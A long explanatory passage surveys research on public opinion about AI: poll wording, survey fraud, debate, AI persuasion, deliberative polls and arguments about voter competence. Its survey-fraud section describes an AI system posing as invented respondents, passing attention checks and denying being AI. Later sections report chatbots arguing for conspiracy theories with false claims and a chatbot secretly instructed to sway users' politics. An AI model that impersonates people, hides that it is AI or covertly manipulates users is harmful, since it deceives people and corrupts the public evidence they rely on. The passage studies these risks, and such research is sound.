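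Roser's title is slightly too strong, because a different question can remove the negative majority. A 2025 Ipsos poll asked Americans whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and they split 42% to 41%. To find out why, Second Raven put the same statement to 500 US adults in October 2025 for *What Do People Really Think About AI?* Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked the respondents what they had pictured. Most had thought of tools like ChatGPT, but others had thought of search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic.

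| What people considered | Share of respondents | More benefits | More drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. The interviews do not show that, because they took place after people had answered, and someone who already disliked AI might mention job losses to justify the answer. A better test would, before respondents answered, ask a random half to think about their own use of AI and the other half to think about society. The finding is still a good reason to distrust a single percentage about "AI". Two people who agree that chatbots are handy and that automation threatens jobs can give opposite answers if one pictures chatbots and the other pictures automation.

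### Belief without priority

Many people who say that AI could be catastrophic do not treat it as an important political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June. 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two issues.

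That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in 14 of the voters who thought extinction likely. Among all other voters, about one in 18 put AI in their top two. Rounding makes both figures uncertain, but thinking extinction likely seems to have had little connection with making AI a priority.

Many of the 27% may not have really believed it. In the earlier experiment with sliders and buttons, people's estimates of extinction risk depended partly on the answer format. But others may have believed it and had sensible reasons for naming other issues. They might think that no politician can prevent it, or that rent and medical bills are more urgent this year. They might also have put AI third, which the question would not record. The poll therefore does not show that these people "don't care".

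Questions about concern produce larger numbers than questions about likelihood. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 35% were somewhat concerned and 38% very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This is consistent with the 27%, because people can be very concerned about something they think is unlikely, as a parent might be about a 2% chance of losing a child.

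An issue that ranks low in polls today may not stay low. Zaller distinguishes opinions that people state in surveys but do not vote on from latent opinions, which may not show in polls but can matter later. His example is President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls showed no such deep commitment. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, similarly compares AI to abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened. Concern about AI could grow in the same way after a disaster or large job losses, but the June poll cannot show whether it will.

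### Who is answering?

These percentages describe the public only if the respondents resemble it. The five surveys that Roser chose recruited people at random, for instance by writing to randomly selected addresses. Many other polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, usually for small payments. Roser left these out and gives an example of how they can mislead. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

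Careless answers distort estimates of rare opinions the most. Suppose that 10% of respondents click "yes" or "no" at random. If half of the public agrees with a statement, the poll will still show 50%. If 2% agree, it will show 6.8%, more than three times the true figure. An opt-in poll might therefore be roughly right about whether people want safety tests but badly wrong about how many want to ban all computers.

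Respondents at home can also get help. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 60% of US adults said they had used AI to look up the answer to a question, and nothing stops them from doing so during a survey. This can affect opinions as well as test scores, because someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar bill will answer based on both the chatbot's description and the pollster's.

An AI system can also complete the whole survey. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one that took on an invented person's age, education and politics and kept its answers consistent with them. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. The main model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, is now far behind the best models.

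Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents, depending on the poll, would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls shortly before the 2024 presidential election. So few were needed because the race was close. In a sample of 1,600, a one-point lead amounts to 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse it. Larger leads take many more fake answers to reverse. Reversing the 18-point lead of SB 1047's opponents in the Chamber's poll would have taken more than 180 fake supporters. Westwood thinks that samples drawn from postal addresses are probably immune, because a fraudster cannot volunteer for them.

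Whether this is happening on a large scale is a separate question. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying in a panel, where a fake member must build up a credible history and get past the company's checks on devices and unusual patterns. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody else can test the system. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected their reply. One author works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

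The best available estimate of how many survey responses come from bots is also from Prolific. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study that tested 13 suppliers of respondents. Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the suppliers as probably not human. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from the other supplier, Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most of the flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than modern chatbots.

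In a test in the same study, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and none of the 124 completed by humans. This doesn't show how well it would do against a system built to evade it. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't test the detector and that Prolific has a financial interest in the result. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, so its figures may be too low for less selective surveys.

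Other studies suggest that imitation and detection are both improving. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing text detectors easily caught simple uses of a chatbot but were close to chance against systems that imitated a whole respondent. Combining clues from how those systems behaved throughout the survey raised the average AUC by 0.14 over the best existing detector. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), AI agents often admitted to being AI and declined surveys meant for humans. Westwood's system never admitted it when asked directly, because it was instructed to answer like a human. A model's tendency to disclose that it is AI therefore offers little protection when someone instructs it to hide this.

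Panel companies can also check who is answering. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) describes verifying phone numbers, matching members to public records and comparing their answers across surveys. This is a company's account of its own product, but such checks have the advantage of not depending on how human an answer looks.

For now, dishonest humans are probably a larger problem than AI-written answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation that found people trading advice on how to get into paid surveys, and buying and selling worker accounts. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. Stopping AI-written answers would not remove these people from a poll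 on AI regulation.

### How to check an AI poll

The first thing to look for in a poll is the full wording of the question and of the questions before it. A Politico newsletter reported the Chamber's 46% before the Chamber had published the question behind it. Fox News warns in the notes to one of its AI polls that question wording and order, as well as sampling error, can influence results.

If respondents could not have answered without the pollster's description, the result is mostly a reaction to that description. A reader can then ask whether an opponent of the sponsor would accept the description as fair, and whether respondents could answer "unsure". If both sides have run polls, the lowest support and the lowest opposition found in any of them are useful rough minimums. For SB 1047, these were about 28% support and 20% opposition.

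Reports of a change in opinion should compare polls that used the same wording. Pew's ratio of concerned to excited Americans rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026, but the 2021 question was worded differently. It began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Much of the rise is probably real because it is so large, but the change in wording may account for some of it.

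The margin of error should allow for weighting, which pollsters use to correct for having too many people of one kind, such as graduates. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 1,330 respondents and a design effect of 1.68, so the sample is only as precise as 1,330 / 1.68 ≈ 790 people chosen at random. This widens the margin from 2.7 to about 3.5 points. The Chamber's 3.09 points is the margin for 1,005 people without this allowance, which is partly why its poll looks more precise than the July one. For an opt-in panel, even a properly calculated margin does not cover the difference between people who join and people who don't.

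Readers should also be able to find out how many of a poll's respondents were human, because some companies now sell surveys in which AI systems stand in for the public. The sample size alone does not distinguish these surveys from polls of people. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, would require pollsters to disclose the number of human respondents, the tasks for which they used AI, and how humans checked the work.

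Finally, wide support for a policy in a poll is weak evidence of how much people would give up for it. Readers can learn more from questions that make respondents choose, such as whether they would accept slower medical progress in return for stricter safety tests, or which two issues will decide their vote.

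## Do time, information and opposing arguments improve people's judgement?

Polls and tests mostly measure how well people judge a claim unaided, with a minute or two to think and nobody to question. Jurors have more help, since they hear both sides before they decide. Someone who judges badly unaided may judge well with such help. Researchers have tested debates between two advocates, conversations with an AI that supplies evidence, and mini-publics.

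### Debates before a lay judge

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which is right. This should work if refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested the idea on 507 people in five groups. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the main debate group, each participant chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words. Another group questioned a single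 adviser, which defended either the true statement or the false one.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 68 people, 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics, to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. The advocates were copies of GPT-4o with access to sources, and participants could question them over three rounds. In total, participants judged 448 debates and had 448 conversations with a single adviser.

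| Study | Kind of help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy in both studies, and a single adviser did not. The larger gain, in the study by Carro and colleagues, is good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but weak evidence that it made them good judges. They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The debate group happened to start below 50% accuracy, so guessing the second time would also have improved its score. Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because debate changed far more answers from wrong to right than from right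 to wrong. But the percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after the debate, and guessing would produce a result at least that far from half about one time in six. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them.

The comparison with a single adviser depends on how often the adviser is right. In the COVID-19 study, it argued for the truth only about half the time. The published results imply that people ended up agreeing with it in 84% of the conversations in which it was right and 63% of those in which it was wrong. That is a d' of about 0.67, close to the 0.62 in Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment. If those rates held for an adviser that was right a share p of the time, people's accuracy would be

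0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

People with a single adviser would be right more often than the 70.1% reached after a debate if the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. If the adviser was right 95% of the time, people would be right about 82% of the time. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows whether the adviser is reliable, as when a company describes the safety of its own product. For everyday questions to a good chatbot, one answer may serve people better than two advocates, one of whom must be wrong.

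Debate also improved calibration. The average Brier score was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a conversation with a single adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 a person would get by always answering 50%.

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, an advantage that could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about seven points after a debate in both groups, so the smaller advantage doesn't show that sceptics are less open to argument. The advantage differed because the single adviser made the mainstream group less accurate (from 63.4% to 56.0%) and the sceptics, if anything, more accurate (from 59.3% to 64.3%).

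Both experiments matched each advocate with an equally able opponent, but in public arguments about AI, one side may have more money, better speakers or undisclosed evidence. The experiments also needed questions with known answers, so they don't show whether debate would help people judge a premise that experts dispute, such as whether advanced AI systems will resist being switched off.

### Why conversations with an AI change minds

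A conversation can give people much more information than a short debate. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI restated the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with an AI that argued against it, and rated their confidence again.

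The first experiment had 1,290 participants, whose confidence averaged about 80 at the start. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| The instructions presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
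| The AI tried to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| The AI tried to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without facts, the AI used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, which were much less effective. In the second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, confidence fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory, compared with 1.4 points after one about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the full conversation's effect. This suggests that people mostly lacked information that addressed their particular reasons for believing, rather than a patient listener.

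The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so rapport or length might still matter a little. The version without facts also removed several things at once, including sources, precise claims and logical objections. Most people stayed on the side they started on. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had leaned towards believing their theory leaned against it after the conversation.

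To find out whether people can also tell good evidence from bad, researchers need an AI that argues for the false side too.

### The same method can mislead

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check. The table shows the first three of their four studies, each with 814 to 1,092 participants.

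| Version of GPT-4o | Average rise when it argued for the theory | Average fall when it argued against | Share of its claims that were clearly false when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two studies, the AI was about as persuasive when it argued for a conspiracy theory as when it argued against one. Discrimination, the shift after good arguments minus the shift after bad ones, was −1.5 and 1.0 points, neither clearly different from zero. Participants in the first study rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 out of 5) than the arguments against them (3.84). The main sign of better judgement was that more people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory (16%) than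 when it argued for it (7%).

The third study is more encouraging. When the AI was instructed to be accurate, it was more than twice as persuasive against the theories as for them. Perhaps people can weigh evidence reasonably well but cannot tell whether someone has made it up. Or the instruction may have made the AI argue for the theories less forcefully. If the first explanation is right, checking the facts on both sides would improve public debate about AI more than teaching people to spot bad reasoning.

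Corrections also worked. After the first study, the people whom the AI had misled learned in a second AI conversation which of its claims were false. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, though, someone who has heard a false argument may never hear the correction. Safeguards in the model are another protection, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every instruction to promote a conspiracy theory.

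### Political persuasion in everyday use

Facts, or apparent facts, also seem to make AI more persuasive about politics. Costello, Pennycook and Rand cite two experiments from 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues tested different strategies on British political issues and found that an AI was most persuasive when they told it to use a lot of facts and evidence. Lin and colleagues tested AI canvassers during the Canadian and Polish elections and found them much less persuasive without factual claims.

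In most such experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used a normal chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

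| | Eight weeks of hints | One open argument |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hints had little effect partly because participants rarely saw them. Although the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy, the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants in that group never saw it mentioned.

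Rarity isn't the full explanation. The instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, the effect on each of them was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

which is still only about a fifth of the effect of one open argument. The hints were also short, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. A passing remark gives people little evidence to respond to.

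The small effect therefore doesn't show that the voters had good judgement. People who received the hints rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it, so some did notice something. But the open argument moved both supporters and opponents of basic income towards the side the AI argued for. That may be sensible if each group had rarely heard the other side's best arguments, but it also means that their final opinion depended on which side that was.

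A company that wanted to turn users against AI regulation would probably achieve little with occasional hints. Open persuasion could achieve much more, but Velez and colleagues point out that users and regulators would notice it more easily. Their experiment covered one issue and one cautious set of instructions, so a bolder company might have more success. Even a small effect could matter, since a one-point shift can decide a close election.

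### How a deliberative poll works

Mini-publics give participants information, opposing arguments and time. James Fishkin, who now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, devised the deliberative poll, one kind of mini-public, in 1988. It is meant to overcome what he calls rational ignorance. Fishkin told democracy.community that voters have little reason to study an issue when each has one vote among millions, but that a person's voice counts in a group of ten.

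The organisers first survey a sample chosen to resemble the population, then invite some of its members to take part. Participants receive briefing papers that set out proposals with arguments for and against each. They discuss these in small groups and agree on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views, who answer them in front of everyone. The groups usually repeat this several times over a weekend. Finally, each person retakes the survey in private.

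A control group answers both surveys but does not take part. The organisers can then calculate

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

The subtraction removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as those caused by a news story that weekend. If the survey includes factual questions, the same formula measures how much people learned.

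A citizens' assembly uses similar materials and experts but usually lasts longer, often several weekends, so its members have more time to learn. They also have to agree on joint recommendations, so the result may partly reflect who negotiated best. Without a control group, researchers cannot calculate the assembly's effect in this way.

### Deliberative polls on AI

The largest of the Stanford lab's deliberative polls described here took place in October 2023, when Meta, the lab and the Behavioural Insights Team asked people how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 1,545 participants and a control group of 1,108. The participants considered 38 proposals, such as making chatbots as humanlike as possible, and answered general questions about AI.

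| Country | Participants | Said AI has a positive impact, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 402 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 414 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 393 | 49.8% | 54.4% |

These figures show how participants changed, without subtracting any change in the control group. Some of the change looks like learning. Agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data, which is true, rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States, but by only 2.9 in Brazil and 3.9 in Germany. Simple enthusiasm is a poor explanation for the results in Spain and the United States, because participants there became considerably more aware of a weakness of chatbots while also becoming more positive about AI.

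Other changes can't be checked against known correct answers. Agreement that chatbots will make students lose their ability to think critically fell in every country, by between 0.7 and 7.1 points. Participants may have responded reasonably to good arguments, or they may have heard the case for chatbots from better speakers.

So it matters who chooses the experts and writes the briefing papers. In the 2023 forum, an advisory committee vetted the papers and supplied many of the experts. Even when the papers are balanced, the choice of questions can limit what people conclude. The forum's proposals covered twelve topics, including romantic relationships with chatbots and the use of people's past conversations. None covered whether companies should slow the development of more powerful systems, so participants who favoured a slowdown had no proposal to support.

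A later forum raises the same concern. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names six companies that took part, including Meta and Microsoft, and says that academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing papers for balance. Participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were open to these with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. This distinction is sensible and gives product designers something definite to do. However, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, one of the guiding questions was where users see the most value in agents, which assumes that agents have some value.

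Organisers can also take the agenda from a law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Legislators had already chosen the proposals, so the organisers had less room to steer the discussion, though they still had to decide how to explain the proposals.

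### Who agrees to attend

For the 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, a third of whom were interested in taking part. YouGov invited most of these and kept the rest for the control group. Of those invited, 39% took part, so roughly one in eight of those interviewed was both willing to attend and likely to turn up.

Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and consider them generalisable to each country's population. But weighting can't correct for differences in curiosity or free time, which may have affected who took part. About 60% of participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot less than a year after ChatGPT's release, which suggests an unusual interest in the technology.

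The control group can't reveal this problem, because its members had also said they were interested. Comparing it with the participants shows only whether the interested people who came differed from other interested people. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, the two groups' initial opinions differed significantly on one to three proposals, about as many as one would expect by chance. In Germany they differed on 13 of 36. Comparing the participants with the two-thirds of people who did not want to take part would be more useful.

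Uneven turnout also weakens the comparison between the groups. YouGov divided interested people between the event and the control group, but 74% of the controls completed the study, compared with 39% of those invited to the event. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may also be more willing to change their minds about them. The formula above removes differences in the groups' initial views, but not differences in how readily people change their minds.

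### Whether the new opinion is better

Several deliberations have made people more favourable to AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises another controlled experiment, in which Arnesen and colleagues found that people who had learned about concrete uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of it. This may be because unfamiliar technology seems more frightening than it is, or because concrete examples show people how AI can help while the risks remain abstract. A deliberation on extinction risk might move opinion the other way, as Soares's talk at Harvard did.

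*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging AI persuasion. It treats a chatbot's influence as more likely to be good if it shifts people's opinions in the same direction as deliberation does. The study found that the two kinds of shift were correlated, which is reassuring for anyone who already trusts deliberation. But chatbots and the polls' briefing papers may draw on the same arguments, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that either improves people's opinions.

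Questions with known answers would give better evidence. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, one group discussed the debate afterwards, in sets of two to four people with a neutral coordinator. The debate had raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%. Combining people's separate answers by majority vote worked better, raising the accuracy of group decisions from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. The discussions lasted only three to ten minutes, so a weekend of discussion might do more. But the result is a reason not to assume that talking to other citizens improves judgement more than hearing the arguments alone.

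Organisers could test this by sending a third group the briefing papers without inviting them to the event. If their opinions and knowledge changed about as much as the participants' did, the information would account for most of the change, as it seems to in the conspiracy experiments. A fourth group could have the same time to think but no papers, because the existing polls cannot isolate the effect of time.

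### A few hundred people and millions of others

With 202 participants, a result near 50% has a margin of sampling error of about seven percentage points either way, and with 52 it is about 14. The true margins are wider, because people in the same small group influence each other. If members of a group of ten ended up with opinions correlated at 0.1, the design effect would be

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

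so 202 people would count as about 106, and the margin would be between nine and ten points. That is still precise enough to tell strong support for a proposal from strong opposition, but not to settle a close question.

Even a larger sample could show only what the public might think after a similar weekend. Whether that gives a mini-public any authority over people who weren't there is a political question. In practice, a government that followed the participants' advice might also face voters who still held their old opinions and had heard none of the arguments behind the advice.

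One response is to let many more people deliberate. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin asks whether automated moderation could make this possible and whether participants would become more thoughtful voters. Software already ran the small groups in the 2023 forum. It managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members to talk and stepped in when people were rude. Organisers could therefore add groups without adding moderators, but they would still have to find people willing to give up a weekend.

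## Does low measured ability weaken the case for public control of AI?

A mini-public can help a few hundred people judge an issue, but millions of others vote without that help. Many of them would do badly on the tests described so far, and some philosophers and economists think that badly informed voters should have less power. They make the argument about politics in general. Applied to AI, it runs:

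1. People who make decisions that seriously affect others should be competent to make them.
2. Most citizens are not competent to judge claims about AI.
3. Citizens should therefore have less say over AI.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that whoever gained the power citizens lost would use it better. And low scores are a much better argument against a referendum than against an election. In a referendum on how to test a new model for dangerous abilities, every voter would need technical judgement, whereas in an election voters only have to choose politicians, who then appoint other people to work out the tests.

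The American journalist Walter Lippmann made an early version of the argument in *Public Opinion* (1922). He wrote that society is too large and complicated for anyone to observe directly, so people act on the pictures of it in their heads, which come from newspapers, stereotypes and propaganda. He wanted independent experts to study the facts and report them to officials. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he added that nobody, not even someone who followed politics for a living, could be the well-informed citizen of democratic theory. He thought the public's job was mostly to support or oppose the people in charge when a crisis came.

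### A right to competent voters

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) gives a moral reason for demanding competence. He imagines three juries. One ignores the evidence, another convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and the last convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that no court should enforce these verdicts, even if the defendants happen to be guilty, because the jurors exposed them to undue risk. These cases lead him to the competence principle, under which it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or seriously alter their prospects, because of an incompetent decision. Governments do all these things and voters choose governments, so Brennan applies the principle to voters too and suggests an exam, like a driving test, for the right to vote. Philosophers call such a system epistocracy, or rule by those who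 know.

The competence principle concerns how people reach a decision, not whether the decision is right, so it is hard to apply to AI test scores. A person can get a perfect score and still vote out of spite, or compare two candidates' records carefully without ever having heard of a token. AI tests also have no pass mark for voters. And there is much stronger evidence that people misjudge chatbots' answers than that they misjudge arguments about AI risk, on which the studies were inconclusive.

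### Errors that do not cancel out

An election can pick the better policy even if most voters are ignorant. Suppose that 10% of voters know which of two AI policies is better and the other 90% vote at random. The random votes split evenly, so the better policy wins with 10% + 45% = 55% of the vote. The economist Bryan Caplan explains in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* that many economists accept some version of this argument, which he wrote the book to refute.

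Caplan objects that ignorant voters do not choose at random. In the example, the worse policy wins if 56% of them lean towards it. *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), a Cato Unbound essay based on the book, gives evidence of such leanings from a survey that put the same questions to economists and the American public. It found that 47% of the public thought too many immigrants were a major reason the economy was not doing better, while 80% of economists thought this was not a reason at all. Adjusting for income, job security, gender and race reduced the gaps between the two groups only slightly, so economists' comfortable lives do not seem to explain them.

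Caplan argues that people indulge in beliefs that feel good when being wrong doesn't hurt them. Someone who underestimates the harm of heavy drinking can ruin their own life, but someone who is wrong about immigration gets the same government they would have had if they were right. If he is right, we should expect people to be more careful with claims made by an AI than with claims about AI. A patient who believes a chatbot's bad advice about a medicine may suffer for it, while a voter who believes a false claim about AI regulation will hardly notice any effect.

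The public makes systematic errors about AI, such as underestimating how fast it would improve, but experts have also underestimated this. Caplan's method also needs experts who broadly agree with each other and disagree with the public. Experts disagree with each other about extinction from AI, and their views on regulation are close to the public's, so a politician who followed them instead of the voters on regulation might do much the same thing.

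### Voting by cues

Voters may also need less knowledge than a test requires. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed Californians who voted in 1988 on five complicated proposals to reform insurance. Badly informed voters who knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed ones. Someone who wanted cheaper insurance did not have to read the proposals if they knew which ones the insurers backed.

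Lupia's result is good evidence that people can score low on a quiz and still vote sensibly, but it has two weaknesses. His scale raised people's knowledge scores when they left questions blank, which makes the comparison less clear. Also, matching the votes of well-informed people shows good judgment only if those people vote well.

Cues also work best when voters know what the endorser wants. Insurers' interests were fairly obvious. But Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated such companies. A voter who distrusted AI companies might have opposed the bill because he supported it.

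Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2001), in *The Political Environment and Citizen Competence*, are more cautious than Lupia about such shortcuts. They tested how well people could make trade-offs between competing goals for healthcare reform, and argue that whether the political environment improves citizens' judgement depends on the information people get and their motivation to use it. Low scores on questions about AI may therefore partly reflect poor news coverage or misleading campaigns, which a voter exam would not fix.

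Relying on other people is normal outside politics too. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, notes that 30% to 60% of people get basic political questions wrong in surveys, but that they do no better when asked what is in their food or how their machines work. They manage anyway because they rely on mechanics, doctors and friends who know more. Christiano uses this against Caplan's favourite remedy of leaving more decisions to the market. Consumers are as badly informed as voters, so moving a decision to the market doesn't mean that better-informed people will make it.

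### Condorcet's jury theorem

Cues have a drawback, which is that people who follow the same cue make the same mistakes. A result from 1785 shows how much this can matter. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of being right, and whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%. For a group of n voters it is roughly

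P(majority right) ≈ Φ( (p − ½) × √n / √(p(1 − p)) )

where Φ gives the share of the bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With p = .51 and n = 1,001, the number in the brackets is about 0.63, and 74% of the curve lies below it.

| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority of 1,001 | Majority of 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 74% | 98% |
| 49% | 26% | 2% |

Large groups therefore magnify small differences in ability. If each voter is slightly more likely to be right than a coin flip, the majority will usually be right, and if each is slightly less likely, it will usually be wrong. Existing tests cannot show which row describes voters on AI policy, because they include no questions about policies whose results are known.

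The assumption of independence is even harder to satisfy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, a secret ballot stops voters from copying each other but does not make their errors independent, since they have still seen the same evidence and heard the same stories. Suppose that the main news story about an AI bill is accurate 60% of the time, and that each voter then has a 60% chance of being right. The rest of the time it is misleading, and each voter's chance is 40%. The average voter is right

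0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%

of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of 10,001 such voters would be right more than 99.9% of the time. In fact the majority would nearly always be right when the story was accurate and wrong when it was misleading, so it would be right about 60% of the time. That is still better than a single voter, but adding ten million more voters would not improve it. One misleading description that reaches everybody, like a slanted poll question, can defeat an electorate of any size.

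Even a small group with a shared source can swing the result. Suppose that 9,701 of the 10,001 voters judge independently and are right 51% of the time, while the other 300 all vote as the same chatbot suggests. The chatbot is right 80% of the time, so those 300 are now much better judges individually. Yet the majority is right only about 83% of the time, down from 98% when all 10,001 judged independently. The independent voters typically give the correct side a lead of about 194 votes, which is usually too small to outweigh the 300 wrong votes cast when the chatbot is wrong.

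Real voters were never independent of one another, and a good chatbot might replace a worse source that they already shared. But using several chatbots would not restore much independence, since their answers tend to be similar.

### Diversity

The political theorist Hélène Landemore puts more weight on variety than on numbers. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large and diverse group can make better decisions than a small group of experts who think alike, because its members notice different things. The argument draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, including this result about guesses:

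squared error of the average guess = average squared error of the guesses − variance of the guesses

Suppose three people guess how long a task AI will be able to complete next year, and the right answer is ten hours. If they guess 4, 9 and 20 hours, their average is 11, only one hour out. Their individual errors are large (an average squared error of about 45.7), but the guesses are so spread out (a variance of about 44.7) that the errors nearly cancel. If they guess 2, 3 and 4 hours, their average is 3, which is seven hours out and hardly any better than the typical guess.

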